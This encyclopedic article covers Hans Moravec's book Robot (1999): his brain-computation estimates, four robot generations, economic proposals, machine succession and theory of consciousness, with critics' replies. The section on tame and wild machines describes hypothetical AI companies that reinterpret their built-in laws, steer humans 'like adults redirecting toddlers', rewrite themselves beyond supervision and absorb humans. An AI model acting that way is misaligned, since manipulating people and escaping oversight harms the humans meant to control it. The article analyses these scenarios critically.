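# Hans Moravec's Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind (1999): Its Argument, Reception and Record

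## From Mind Children to Robot: how much computing a mind needs, 1978 to 1998

Oxford University Press published the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* in late 1998, with a 1999 date. Moravec argues that cheap computers will match the human brain within a few decades, and that robots run by them will pass through roughly the same stages as animal minds did in evolution. He expects the robots' descendants to then replace humanity as the leading intelligence, and thinks people should welcome them as their children.

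Moravec, born in 1948, had by then spent more than twenty years trying to make robots see. As a doctoral student at Stanford he worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled machine with a television camera, which a large computer steered remotely. According to Charles Platt's profile *Superhumanism*, the 1979 robot reached its destination three times out of four and took five hours to cover 90 feet. Moravec then moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he helped set up the Robotics Institute in 1980 and was still building robots when *Robot* came out.

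The Cart was slow because its computer was slow. In the book's preface, which Moravec put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he describes each camera view as a mosaic of a million points. The Stanford computer took seconds to go through every point once, minutes to find a few patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision does far more every tenth of a second. He concluded that computers would need about a million times more power to match people.

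His adviser John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, disagreed. Moravec made his case in a memo, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), and McCarthy answered the same month in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). McCarthy thought that existing computers, with good enough programs, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the power, but he conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

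### Moravec's paradox

The quarrel rested on an observation now called Moravec's paradox: adult reasoning is easy for machines, while the perception and movement of a small child are hard. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, writes that this came as a shock in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Reasoning programs already worked about as well as college freshmen, but the robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster chess as long as somebody typed in the moves, but robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine to move the pieces.

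Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but this was hard to see before there were computers to compare them with. In *Mind Children* (1988), he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", a passage that Leithauser (1989) quoted in *No Loyalty to DNA* in the New Yorker. In the 1991 essay, he roughly estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and common sense.

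A skill's age can't fully explain why it resists automation. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Erdil therefore proposes that a skill resists automation if it is old and if doing it better also brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction.

Moravec concluded from this that machines would overtake people in a particular order. He describes that order in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), an article that makes the same argument as the book's third chapter. He compares human abilities to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, and computing power to a flood rising over it. By 1998 the water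 had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

### Three forecasts in twenty years

A version of the 1976 memo appeared in the science fiction magazine Analog as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). In it, Moravec derived the factor of a million in two ways. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second to a million-point picture, while a PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation. The visual system was therefore 1.6 million times faster, a figure he cut tenfold because a program need not process every part of every picture. He also calculated that the brain's 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times a second, had the switching capacity of about a million PDP-10s. Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper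 every five years. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microcomputers found a mass market, and then tenfold every five years as before.

| Version | Computing power for a human mind | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analog* essay, 1978 | about 1 trillion operations per second | about $1 million | in ten years (about 1988) |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second | $10,000 | in forty years (about 2028) |
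| *Robot*, 1998 | 100 trillion operations per second | $1,000 | in forty years (about 2038) |

The figures for computing power, and the reasons for changing them, come from *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec recalls that the Analog essay called for billions of dollars, but the price in the essay is a million. According to the 2004 paper, the billions come from a first draft written in 1974, when he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo program. Updates of the essay predicted human competence in a multimillion-dollar computer in twenty years.

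The estimated difficulty rose tenfold between the two books, which Moravec describes as a slight rise, partly offset by faster growth in computer power. The computer's price also fell tenfold, so *Robot* requires a hundred times more computing per dollar than *Mind Children* did. At one doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold gain takes ten years, and the predicted date slipped by exactly that much.

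*Mind Children* already described the succession by machines and uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer. In its uploading scenario, a robot surgeon replaces the brain layer by layer with a simulation while the patient, still awake, compares the two by pressing a button. The Analog essay has an earlier version, with clumps of about 100 neurons. Kirkus Reviews (1988) found the scenarios a good deal of science fiction fun and their author highly knowledgeable. Leithauser thought the book a tonic, but objected that Moravec assumed the mind is a kind of machine and so skipped the main dispute in the field. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review for the New York Review of Books.

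The sequel to *Mind Children* took years to appear. Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, announced it as *The Age of Mind*, due from Bantam Books in early 1994, but Bantam later canceled it. The Analog columnist Tom Easton (1997), in *Moravec's Mind Age*, had already reviewed the manuscript, by then titled *Mind Age*, and had to shelve the review. Easton called the book to some extent an update of *Mind Children*. Much of the new material was economic and dealt with what happens to people once autonomous machines run industry. The last chapter followed the form of Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and answered the standard objections one by one.

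*Robot* keeps the price curve, the comparison with the retina and the welcome for the successors. It adds a timetable for four generations of robots, which Moravec had sketched in 1991 with a start around 2000 and now postponed to 2010. In the preface he admits that *Mind Children* got one big prediction wrong. There were still no mobile robots to help around the house, because the small companies that built the first security and cleaning robots in the 1980s had found no customers. He then renews the prediction with the words "But, this time for sure!"

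### From a retina to a brain

The 100 trillion operations come from one piece of nerve tissue. The retina, at the back of the eye, is among the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot vision programs do a similar job, so Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, uses it as a conversion rate between nerves and computers. About a million fibers leave the retina through the optic nerve. Each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, where it marks an edge or a movement. The retina handles about ten such images per second, and a good program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. His unit is the MIPS, a million instructions per second:

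1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain

That total, spread over 100 billion neurons, gives each one 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec admits is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He instead has in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. One real advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on what happens inside neurons. When another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that hidden machinery there might increase the total a hundredfold, Moravec answered in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that he had measured what the retina delivers.

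Moravec's multiplier of 100,000 is uncertain by a factor of about three. He describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. At a full centimeter square, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimeters, and his 1,500-cubic-centimeter brain would be 30,000 times larger. A ratio of 100,000 requires a retina about five and a half millimeters on a side, which is consistent with "less than a centimeter" but not established by it. In a later passage, which the Foresight Institute quotes, Moravec used weight instead. He compared 0.02 grams of processing circuitry with a 1,500-gram brain, a ratio of 75,000, and still arrived at 100 million MIPS "in round numbers".

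The choice of what to scale by is a larger source of uncertainty. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina is typical. It is highly stereotyped and has to be flat to work, while the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that may pack in far more computing. Sandberg also preferred to compare neuron counts. The retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion to a trillion, so by that measure the brain is 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. Sandberg concluded that 100 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too low. But scaling by neuron count lowers the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS, because the multiplier is smaller. The upper figure is the one in *Mind Children*, where Moravec had also scaled by neuron count.

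Sandberg's separate estimate from cortical columns is higher. Columns are clusters of about 100 neurons, and Sandberg assumes the cortex has around 100 million of them. If each connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 100 trillion links. At 100 signals per second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. But Sandberg's own starting point of 30 billion cells gives 300 million columns. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, using that figure would make the total nine times larger.

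Moravec replied that volume is a far better guide than neuron count, since evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, using the same material and energy. Brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, which is why the change of method raised the total. He accepted that the retina might mislead. His figure for the brain is too high if vision is so important that evolution perfected the retina, and too low if the need for transparency held the retina back. He rejected counting signals outright, because what matters is the final computation and "not the fuss in doing it". That is a fair reply to the column estimate, but it leaves only the retina to calibrate against. The two men's figures run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS. Open Philanthropy's much later estimate of 10^15 floating-point operations per second falls inside that range if one such operation counts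 as roughly one instruction.

Moravec sees independent support for his estimate in chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS while it played chess, or 1/30 of the estimate for a brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov can apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and takes the near-equal match as confirmation. The confirmation is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/30 is just the number that makes the two figures agree. If the estimate for a brain were 10 billion MIPS, one could find an efficiency of 1/3,000 plausible too.

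### When the hardware arrives

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that on one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their brains cost about $1,000, so the date depended on price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum buys. Moravec had plotted price-performance for 150 machines since 1900. It doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

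An AI program in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS. 100 million MIPS is 200,000 times as much, or 17.6 doublings. The table gives the resulting year for Moravec's estimate and for the lowest and highest figures that follow from Sandberg's comments.

| Doubling time | 1 million MIPS (neuron count) | 100 million MIPS (Moravec) | 10 billion MIPS (cortical columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2009 | 2016 | 2022 |
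| 18 months | 2014 | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2020 | 2033 | 2047 |

Moravec says that "at the present rate" the computers will appear in the 2020s. But the doubling time he had just given as the present rate, 12 months, leads to 2016. The 2020s fit a doubling time of 18 months, so he had either allowed a margin or not done the calculation. Price explains a little of the difference, because the personal computers in AI laboratories cost a few thousand dollars and getting down to $1,000 needs another doubling or two. The table also shows why he could be relaxed about the retina. A hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by seven to thirteen years, and changing the doubling time from one year to two shifts it by about as much or more.

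These dates are for hardware. Moravec gives a later date, about 2040, for robots that reason like people, which come at the end of the four generations. The forty years in the preface refer to that kind of competence. He wasn't always careful about the distinction, and in the peer commentary he speaks of "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, yet AI made little progress, which anyone who believes that computing power sets the pace has to explain. Moravec's explanation is that the computers used for AI did not become more powerful. In *Power and Presence* (1998), his web summary of the chapter, he says that AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations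 at the end of that decade. Budgets per machine fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so a researcher had about 1 MIPS throughout, roughly the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 there was no cheaper class of machine to move down to, so the power available to researchers began to rise. Within a few years programs could read text and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country.

The timing is suggestive, but better methods also arrived in those years, to some extent, and could have produced the same pattern. The character-reading programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-made feature detectors, while their successors learned from examples. Moravec attributes the learning to faster machines, because programs with many parameters need the computing power.

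In the commentary, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer or the best one any researcher had. If he meant the typical one, Hanson argued, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If he meant the best one, he needed to give some evidence about it, because Hanson believed that AI groups had used the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, before 1990. Moravec had tried a Connection Machine in 1992, but communication delays held his program to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

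Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's success stories were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need a lot of computing, and had chosen problems that they thought were held back by a lack of knowledge. Hanson asked why faster machines would help with those problems. Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in skimming off the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether the knowledge would arrive as fast as the hardware. Moravec never quite said yes. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if computing suddenly became abundant, but held that computing was the one that mattered under the conditions of 1998.

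Moravec then built a small model, but its result counted against his own argument. In the model, 1,000 researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and the cost of computing halves every year, so each researcher has 100 million MIPS in year 20. If all but ten are dismissed and the savings are spent on supercomputers, the ten have that power in year 14. Moravec did not believe the ten would succeed, because research depends on luck "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson concluded that a proper model has to include the number of trials and what each one costs. Without some penalty for crowding, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

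McCarthy had made a related objection in 1976, that a slow computer can still do the work, only more slowly. By Moravec's figures, the full analysis of one picture would take 160,000 seconds on the old PDP-10 and 32,000 seconds, about nine hours, on the newer model. If vision lacked only speed, Moravec could let the machine run overnight and show the result. The best reply is in the Analog essay, where Moravec describes how slow machines hinder research. He often had to run tens of images, which took hours, before he could judge a change to his program. He couldn't try ideas that slowed the program tenfold or a hundredfold, because each test would have taken days or weeks. On that account, fast computers matter mainly because they let people try more things. This claim is easier to defend than the one about matching the brain's power, and it implies that the arrival of a 100-million-MIPS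 computer would begin a period of experiment with no fixed length.

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, thought speed was only one condition for machine intelligence. The Fifth Generation project, Japan's large AI program of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, and it had achieved little. Duch said it was still unclear how to represent complex knowledge, how to supply common sense, and how much intelligence depends on having a body. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, and nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, yet AI had been working with computers that fell short by a factor of a hundred million. This explains why earlier failures prove little, but it doesn't answer Duch, who had already granted that speed was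 necessary. Moravec referred him to another chapter of the book for the structure that a fast machine would still need. In that chapter, robots develop in small, useful steps along the path that vertebrate brains once took.

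## What the book predicts: four generations of robots, then minds beyond the human

The book opens with a reason to want such robots. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec explains that human instincts suit life in a tribal village, but culture has since changed much faster than biology can. Each new way of life took longer to teach than the last. Schooling can now take up half a working lifetime, and some people never adjust. Moravec thinks more automation would relieve the strain. Once machines do the work, people would no longer have to keep up with it and could return to something like their old habits.

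### Four generations

Chapter 4 describes universal robots, which people can program for any physical job, much as they program computers for any information task. Moravec expects four generations, a decade apart, and compares each to an animal whose brain its computer roughly matches. The speeds in the table, and the dates for the first and last generations, come from his December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*. The two middle dates follow from the book's preface, which allows a decade for each generation. Most of the household examples come from his 1991 and 1993 essays, which describe the same four generations with earlier dates and slower computers.

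| Date | Animal | MIPS | New ability | New household task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | lizard | 5,000 | sense of space | clean rooms and take out the garbage |
| 2020 | mouse | 100,000 | learning by conditioning | stop hitting the cabinet while chopping beef |
| 2030 | monkey | 5 million | rehearsal in a simulated world | cook a new dish correctly at the first attempt |
| 2040 | human | 100 million | reasoning | hear that the bath is running and go to turn off the tap |

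The lizardlike robot can find its way around. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4* (Moravec, 1998) illustrates this with Dustbot, a small robot vacuum cleaner with 1,000 MIPS of computing power that would come before the universal robot. It has three tiny cameras on each of its four sides, and about once a second it measures the distance to several thousand points. A program adds the measurements to a three-dimensional grid, which records the evidence that each cell is empty or full. The universal robot would do more chores but would follow its program exactly. If it bangs its elbow on a cabinet while making beef Stroganoff, Moravec writes, the owner has to find it another place to work or beg the software company for a fix.

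The mouselike robot can learn from the collision. Its program offers alternatives at every step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and rates the desirability of each with a number. When a "pain" routine detects a problem, it lowers the numbers of the choices just made. A "pleasure" routine raises them when the job goes well or the batteries are full. After enough collisions, the robot uses its other hand without being reprogrammed.

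Those collisions happen in a real kitchen, whereas the monkeylike robot carries a simulation of the kitchen and bangs a simulated elbow against a simulated cabinet until it has learned the job. The simulation also has to cover what things are for and what people want. If someone asked why there were candles on the table, the robot could answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. Moravec thinks this amounts to a kind of consciousness. In the interview with Blair, he says that a robot's fear makes it slow down near danger, and that its love is the habit of estimating what makes its owner happy and doing more of it.

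The last step joins the simulator to a reasoning program. The symbols in such programs had no meaning until a person interpreted them, so a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. Moravec (1993) argues in *The Age of Robots* that a simulator could let a program connect words to things. If somebody mentioned that the bath was running, the robot could simulate the tub overflowing and go to turn off the tap.

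In the 1993 essay, each generation also takes over work that factory supercomputers did for the one before. The lizardlike robot comes with skills that a supercomputer learned for it, while the mouselike robot does some of its own learning. Engineers need simulators to test the mouselike robot's pain and pleasure routines safely, and a decade later the next generation's own computers are fast enough to run a simulator.

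### Evolution as a guide

Moravec trusts this order because evolution followed it successfully, building natural intelligence in small steps that each produced an animal able to survive. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, infers that engineers can do the same without a great theory of the mind. He thinks they have already begun. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises" that danced around a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low, then went in to recharge. Moravec compares their behavior to that of bacteria. The Stanford Cart of 1980 was sluglike, and the robots in his laboratory in 2000 had the computing power of a guppy.

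Moravec also compares how fast nervous systems and computer memories grew. The largest nervous systems went from a few hundred neurons 570 million years ago to about 100 billion in humans. The memory of common large computers went from a few hundred bits around 1940 to tens of billions by 2000, and he expected 100 billion within five years. Computer memory therefore grew about ten million times faster. Matching bits to neurons is arbitrary, as Moravec says, and a large memory doesn't do anything by itself.

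The comparison also conflicts with his timetable. In the preface, Moravec says that evolution took 300 million years to get from insect-like ancestors to something lizardlike, then 150 million to a mouse, 70 million to a monkey and 50 million to a human. At ten million times the speed, those stages take 30, 15, 7 and 5 years. Counting from 1998, the lizardlike robot would arrive in 2028 and the humanlike one in 2055. Moravec concedes that one generation per decade is probably too fast a schedule for the first robots and too slow for the later ones.

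He explains the equal decades by the steady growth of computing, but the numbers don't fit that explanation well either. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in thirty years takes 14.3 doublings, or one about every 25 months. Moravec reported that computing power was doubling every year at the time. At that rate, fast desktop computers would have gone from 1,000 MIPS in 1999 to 2 million in 2010, four hundred times what a lizardlike robot needs. The timetable therefore leaves years for programming, which is sensible, but he doesn't say how he chose the number.

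A more serious difficulty is that each robot has to be worth buying. Insects have been successful for hundreds of millions of years, yet in 1999 only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots, insectlike at best, were at work worldwide. Moravec blamed the cost of installation, since every change of route took an expert programmer, and unreliability, since a robot might work perfectly for a month and then fall down the stairs. He thought customers would accept a robot that went six months between mistakes. That may be right, but the history of vertebrates offers no evidence about what customers will accept.

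Moravec says he would be proved wrong about computing power if robots still couldn't manage some animal or human skill after their computers matched the whole brain. He would take this as a sign that brains have some ability that computers lack.

### A pension for everybody

Chapter 5 covers what happens to people's jobs. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review in the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, Case (2000) describes Moravec's picture of the workforce as a triangle, with a broad base of badly paid jobs and a few elite ones at the tip. Robots enter at the bottom and push people upward until the last of them leave through the top. Case thought automation was instead removing middle managers and skilled production workers, leaving the jobs that were too complex for a machine and those that weren't worth building one for. Moravec's own landscape of abilities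 supports Case, because it puts hand-eye coordination, which much badly paid work requires, among the last things machines will master.

*The Age of Robots*, which shares its title with the chapter, contains an earlier version of its economics. Service workers depend on customers who earn money in farming and manufacturing. If robots replace those customers, money accumulates in the companies and stops circulating, and in the extreme case robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can buy. Company owners would still draw dividends, but Moravec doubts that a majority of voters would tolerate a hereditary class of owners. He mentions a proposal by James Albus, of the National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in automated industries. A government could also tax the robot companies and distribute the money through Social Security, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth.

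His model is Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money pays foreigners to do the work and citizens get free health care, free education and undemanding jobs. He expects people to adapt easily because Stone Age villagers typically worked two to four hours a day, according to Case's summary. The comparison leaves out the main problem, which is that Moravec's robots, unlike the Gulf's foreign workers, eventually become more intelligent than the people they serve.

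### Tame machines and wild ones

This future depends on keeping the machines obedient, so Moravec would reserve voting for humans and build the law into the machines. A robot company's planning could be as sophisticated as needed, because much simpler modules would decide which outcomes count as good. These modules would contain something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or perhaps the whole of corporate law. Such a company would have no motive to cheat. If one broke the law anyway, "police" clauses would require the others to withhold services or use force, and antitrust rules would make overgrown companies split up.

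This works only if people get the rules right before a mistake becomes fatal. Moravec expects some creative interpretations of the law from companies and would correct them during a period of tuning, which assumes that the early mistakes will be small. He also assumes that law-abiding companies can always overpower the rogues. His essay gives a reason to doubt that voters would stay in charge. Companies competing for customers would study human psychology until they could steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", yet these people would have to write the laws that restrain the companies.

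The rules also weaken away from Earth. Moravec would let people improve their bodies and minds within human limits, but anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up human legal status, including income, police protection, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a homestead in space. He calls these people Exes, and uses the same word for the space divisions of companies whose parent firms have failed. Such a division rewrites itself without voters to supervise it, so its built-in laws gradually matter less.

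Exes develop faster than Earth's tame economy and tend to absorb neighbors that fall behind. Moravec writes that absorption may be the routine fate of humans who wait too long to leave. Earth's planetary defense would be tame machines, and he gives no reason to expect them to keep up with the wild ones. In the synopsis he says only that the future belongs to the wild superintelligences, and that people could induce tame ones to protect and support them "for a while".

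### Machines as children

Moravec isn't very alarmed by this because he regards the machines as humanity's children. In the 1991 essay, he argues that people have two kinds of heredity, genes and culture, and that culture already contains far more information. Once robots are fully intelligent, the cultural part can exist without the biological one. In *Robot*, he writes that the machines will "share our goals and values" and calls them "ourselves in more potent form". He thinks people should give them every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute. He adds that their arrival is close to inevitable because every step toward them benefits whoever takes it, though inevitability wouldn't make the succession good.

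The comparison with children is strongest if the machines keep human values, and Moravec's own account suggests they might not. He imagines each Ex has a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changes, but over time constitutions vary, and the more effective ones spread by Darwinian selection. In an article that Hanson quoted with approval in 2000, Moravec writes that long-term survival requires change "in directions not of your own choosing".

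Moravec expects immortal beings with excellent memories to behave decently, because nobody would trade with one known for cheating. This would protect anyone who has something to trade, but humans on Earth would have little to offer a superintelligence, except perhaps as customers of companies that the law still binds.

If the machines lose human values, only descent connects them to us. That counts for something, as parents often love children who reject everything they believe in, though few would accept being killed by them. But parents grow old and can leave something living behind only through children. A species has no fixed lifespan, so humanity doesn't need heirs in the same way.

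Moravec can reply that uploading would let people join the machines instead of being left behind, but in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) he doubts that they would stay human for long. He compares an uploaded mind with a simulated body to someone in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To make a living, it would be tempted to replace its senses with simpler programs, then its innermost mental processes, until it was no longer human in any sense. Uploading therefore lets individuals take part in the succession, but it doesn't preserve what they value any more reliably.

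### From the bush robot to the Mind Fire

The book's most elaborate machine is the bush robot, a stem that branches into smaller and smaller arms. In *Robot Bushes*, an essay on the design, a one-meter stem has a billion fingers after 30 levels of branching, each a thousandth of a millimeter long. After 50 levels, it has 10^15 fingers, each a millionth of a millimeter long. The caption to Moravec's figure in Chapter 5 describes the bush robot as the ultimate physical body, with a mind a million times more powerful than a human one.

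In Chapter 6, physical bodies go out of use. Robots colonize space in an expanding wave. Those at the edge can grow by taking over raw matter. Those behind it have no free territory left, so they compete by making better use of what they have. For Moravec, the best use of matter is computation. He estimates in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that a human brain takes fewer than 10^15 bits to store, or 10^18 with a body and surroundings, so a city of a million people takes 10^24. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the solar system's 10^56 atoms could hold 10^30 such cities. Case mentions a more extreme proposal, a material called Higgsinium, which would require particles that nobody has found but would be a trillion times denser than ordinary matter and could run circuits a million times faster.

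Eventually this thinking matter spreads faster than the robots. Moravec's 1997 essay *The Senses Have No Future* describes a wave of cyberspace that overtakes the wave of colonization. In a passage from the book's earlier draft, which Blair printed, the wave absorbs old Voyager spacecraft, Exes in starships, and entire alien biospheres, and continues them as simulations without their noticing. Moravec presents this as a kind of rescue, since they gain security and a longer future, but he doesn't discuss whether they would have agreed to it.

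Chapter 7 goes further. The synopsis describes a Mind Fire in which physical law gives way to purposes and interpretations. This idea follows from an unusual theory of consciousness that Moravec worked out over a decade of arguments in internet newsgroups.

### Minds in rocks

In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) says that he wanted to rewrite the chapter but didn't have the energy before publication, and he tries a clearer version. He imagines a computer running a conscious mind in a simulated world. From the outside, the machine only steps through a series of states. An engineer might read a piece of its memory as a number, while someone else reads the same piece as a mood, so an interpretation connects the machine to the mind. Then the only person who knows the right interpretation dies, and the device for talking to the mind is lost. Later somebody finds the notes and rebuilds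 the device, and the mind tells a long story about what it did in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the mind existed all along because it was interpreting itself.

He then has to decide which interpretations are allowed. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, a longer essay on the same ideas, Moravec (1998) finds nowhere to draw a line. With a big enough table, one could match the ticks of a clock to the history of any world. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had noticed that if the right interpretation is enough for consciousness, the jostling atoms of a rock also contain a mind. Putnam found this impossible to believe and gave up the theory.

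Moravec kept the theory and accepted that the rock contains minds. Like Plato, he thinks mathematical objects are real, and he includes every possible world among them. The physical world is just the one that contains human beings. Minds and worlds are therefore everywhere, but almost all of them can be seen only through interpretations too complicated for anyone to find. Superintelligent descendants would find more of them and might learn to travel from one world to another. He also suggests that nobody experiences the end of consciousness, because people always find themselves in worlds where they exist.

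The clock example has an obvious weakness. Anyone who matched the ticks to a person's life would have to write the whole life into the table, and the clock would contribute nothing. A computer simulation is different because a fairly short program can translate it, and because it reacts to what happens. Moravec knows both points. He regards a short translation as merely more practical, and answers that a table could list a reaction to every possible event. But he also compares the set of all interpretations to a library of all possible books, which contains every story but no information. That seems close to admitting that we can learn nothing about minds from the rock.

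If all suffering already exists in some possible world, somebody who runs a simulation full of pain is only looking at it. Moravec accepts this uncomfortable conclusion, and says the harm lies in the effect on the viewer and in the chance that a tortured mind might escape. The same reasoning weakens his case for machines succeeding humans, because building mind children adds no minds to reality if every possible mind already exists. He can still say that people's choices determine which world they go on to experience, but this is a much weaker reason to welcome their replacements.

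### McGinn, Searle and the Chinese Room

In *Hello, HAL*, a New York Times review of *Robot* and two other books, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1999) enjoyed Moravec's predictions but found the theory of consciousness "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible". He also thought that Moravec no longer clearly distinguished virtual from actual reality. Tech Monitor reports a further objection, that all three books rely too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for human.

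Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, answered within days, concentrating on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, an argument McGinn had called "devastating". In it, a person follows written rules to hold an intelligent conversation without understanding any of it, and Searle infers that a computer running a program need not understand anything either. Moravec thinks the understanding is in the changing pattern of the person's notes, and that the person is only one part of a vast paper machine. He says the person would need about 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce each second of conversation. By his own figures it would take even longer, since 100 trillion instructions at one per second come to about three million years.

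This is a good answer to Searle's inference, because one component's ignorance doesn't show that the whole is ignorant. Searle usually responds by imagining that the person memorizes all the rules and notes, so nothing else is left to do the understanding. No one could memorize that much in practice, but Searle's argument is about what is possible in principle.

Moravec says less about McGinn's own complaints. He remarks, reasonably, that someone who rejects the first step of an argument will have trouble with the rest. He defends that step by pointing out that programmers routinely treat one memory pattern as a number and another as a sound, or as a robot's belief. But the dispute is about whether a pattern can mean anything to itself, and in those cases the programmer supplies the meaning.

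Moravec (1999) came closer to an answer a few months later in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, which argues that people credit each other with the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings, and that a machine with the same ability could attribute them to itself without an outside observer. This explains how a machine might come to describe itself as conscious. It doesn't show that the machine would feel anything, because the description is just one more pattern that needs an interpretation. It also doesn't help with the objection to the Turing test, because Moravec again starts from what an observer would find it useful to say about a machine that talks like a person.

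Moravec doesn't deny that he blurs the distinction when it comes to virtual reality. In both letters he mentions the millions of people who play 3D video games, and asks whether worlds hidden in unexpected places are still so hard to believe in. But the players were conscious before they started playing, and the games' popularity isn't evidence that the characters are conscious.

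## Reviews and influence, 1998 to 2005

McGinn's review was one of 18 that Moravec listed on a web page, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*. Many reviewers recommended the book while doubting large parts of it. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders* (1998), published in the academic magazine Lingua Franca, Jim Holt wrote that Moravec had written two books, a sober account of robotics and "a lotus-eating exercise in futurology and speculative metaphysics".

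### Computers, jobs and capitalism

Of the reviewers, John Casti of the Santa Fe Institute accepted the most of Moravec's argument. His review for Nature, *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (Casti, 1999), also covers *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and recommends both books. Casti bases their case on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance in computing helps produce the next one sooner. He writes that all the available evidence supports the law completely, and concludes that machines will soon replace humans as the leading intelligence. But evidence about the speed of computers can't show what a fast computer will be able to do, which is what Moravec's critics disputed.

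Casti was also careless with the figures. He says that the first MIPS took 90 years to achieve and that adding another now takes a day. This makes sense only if he means the computing power that $1,000 buys. According to Moravec, AI researchers already had 1 MIPS in the mid-1960s, on machines that cost $10 million.

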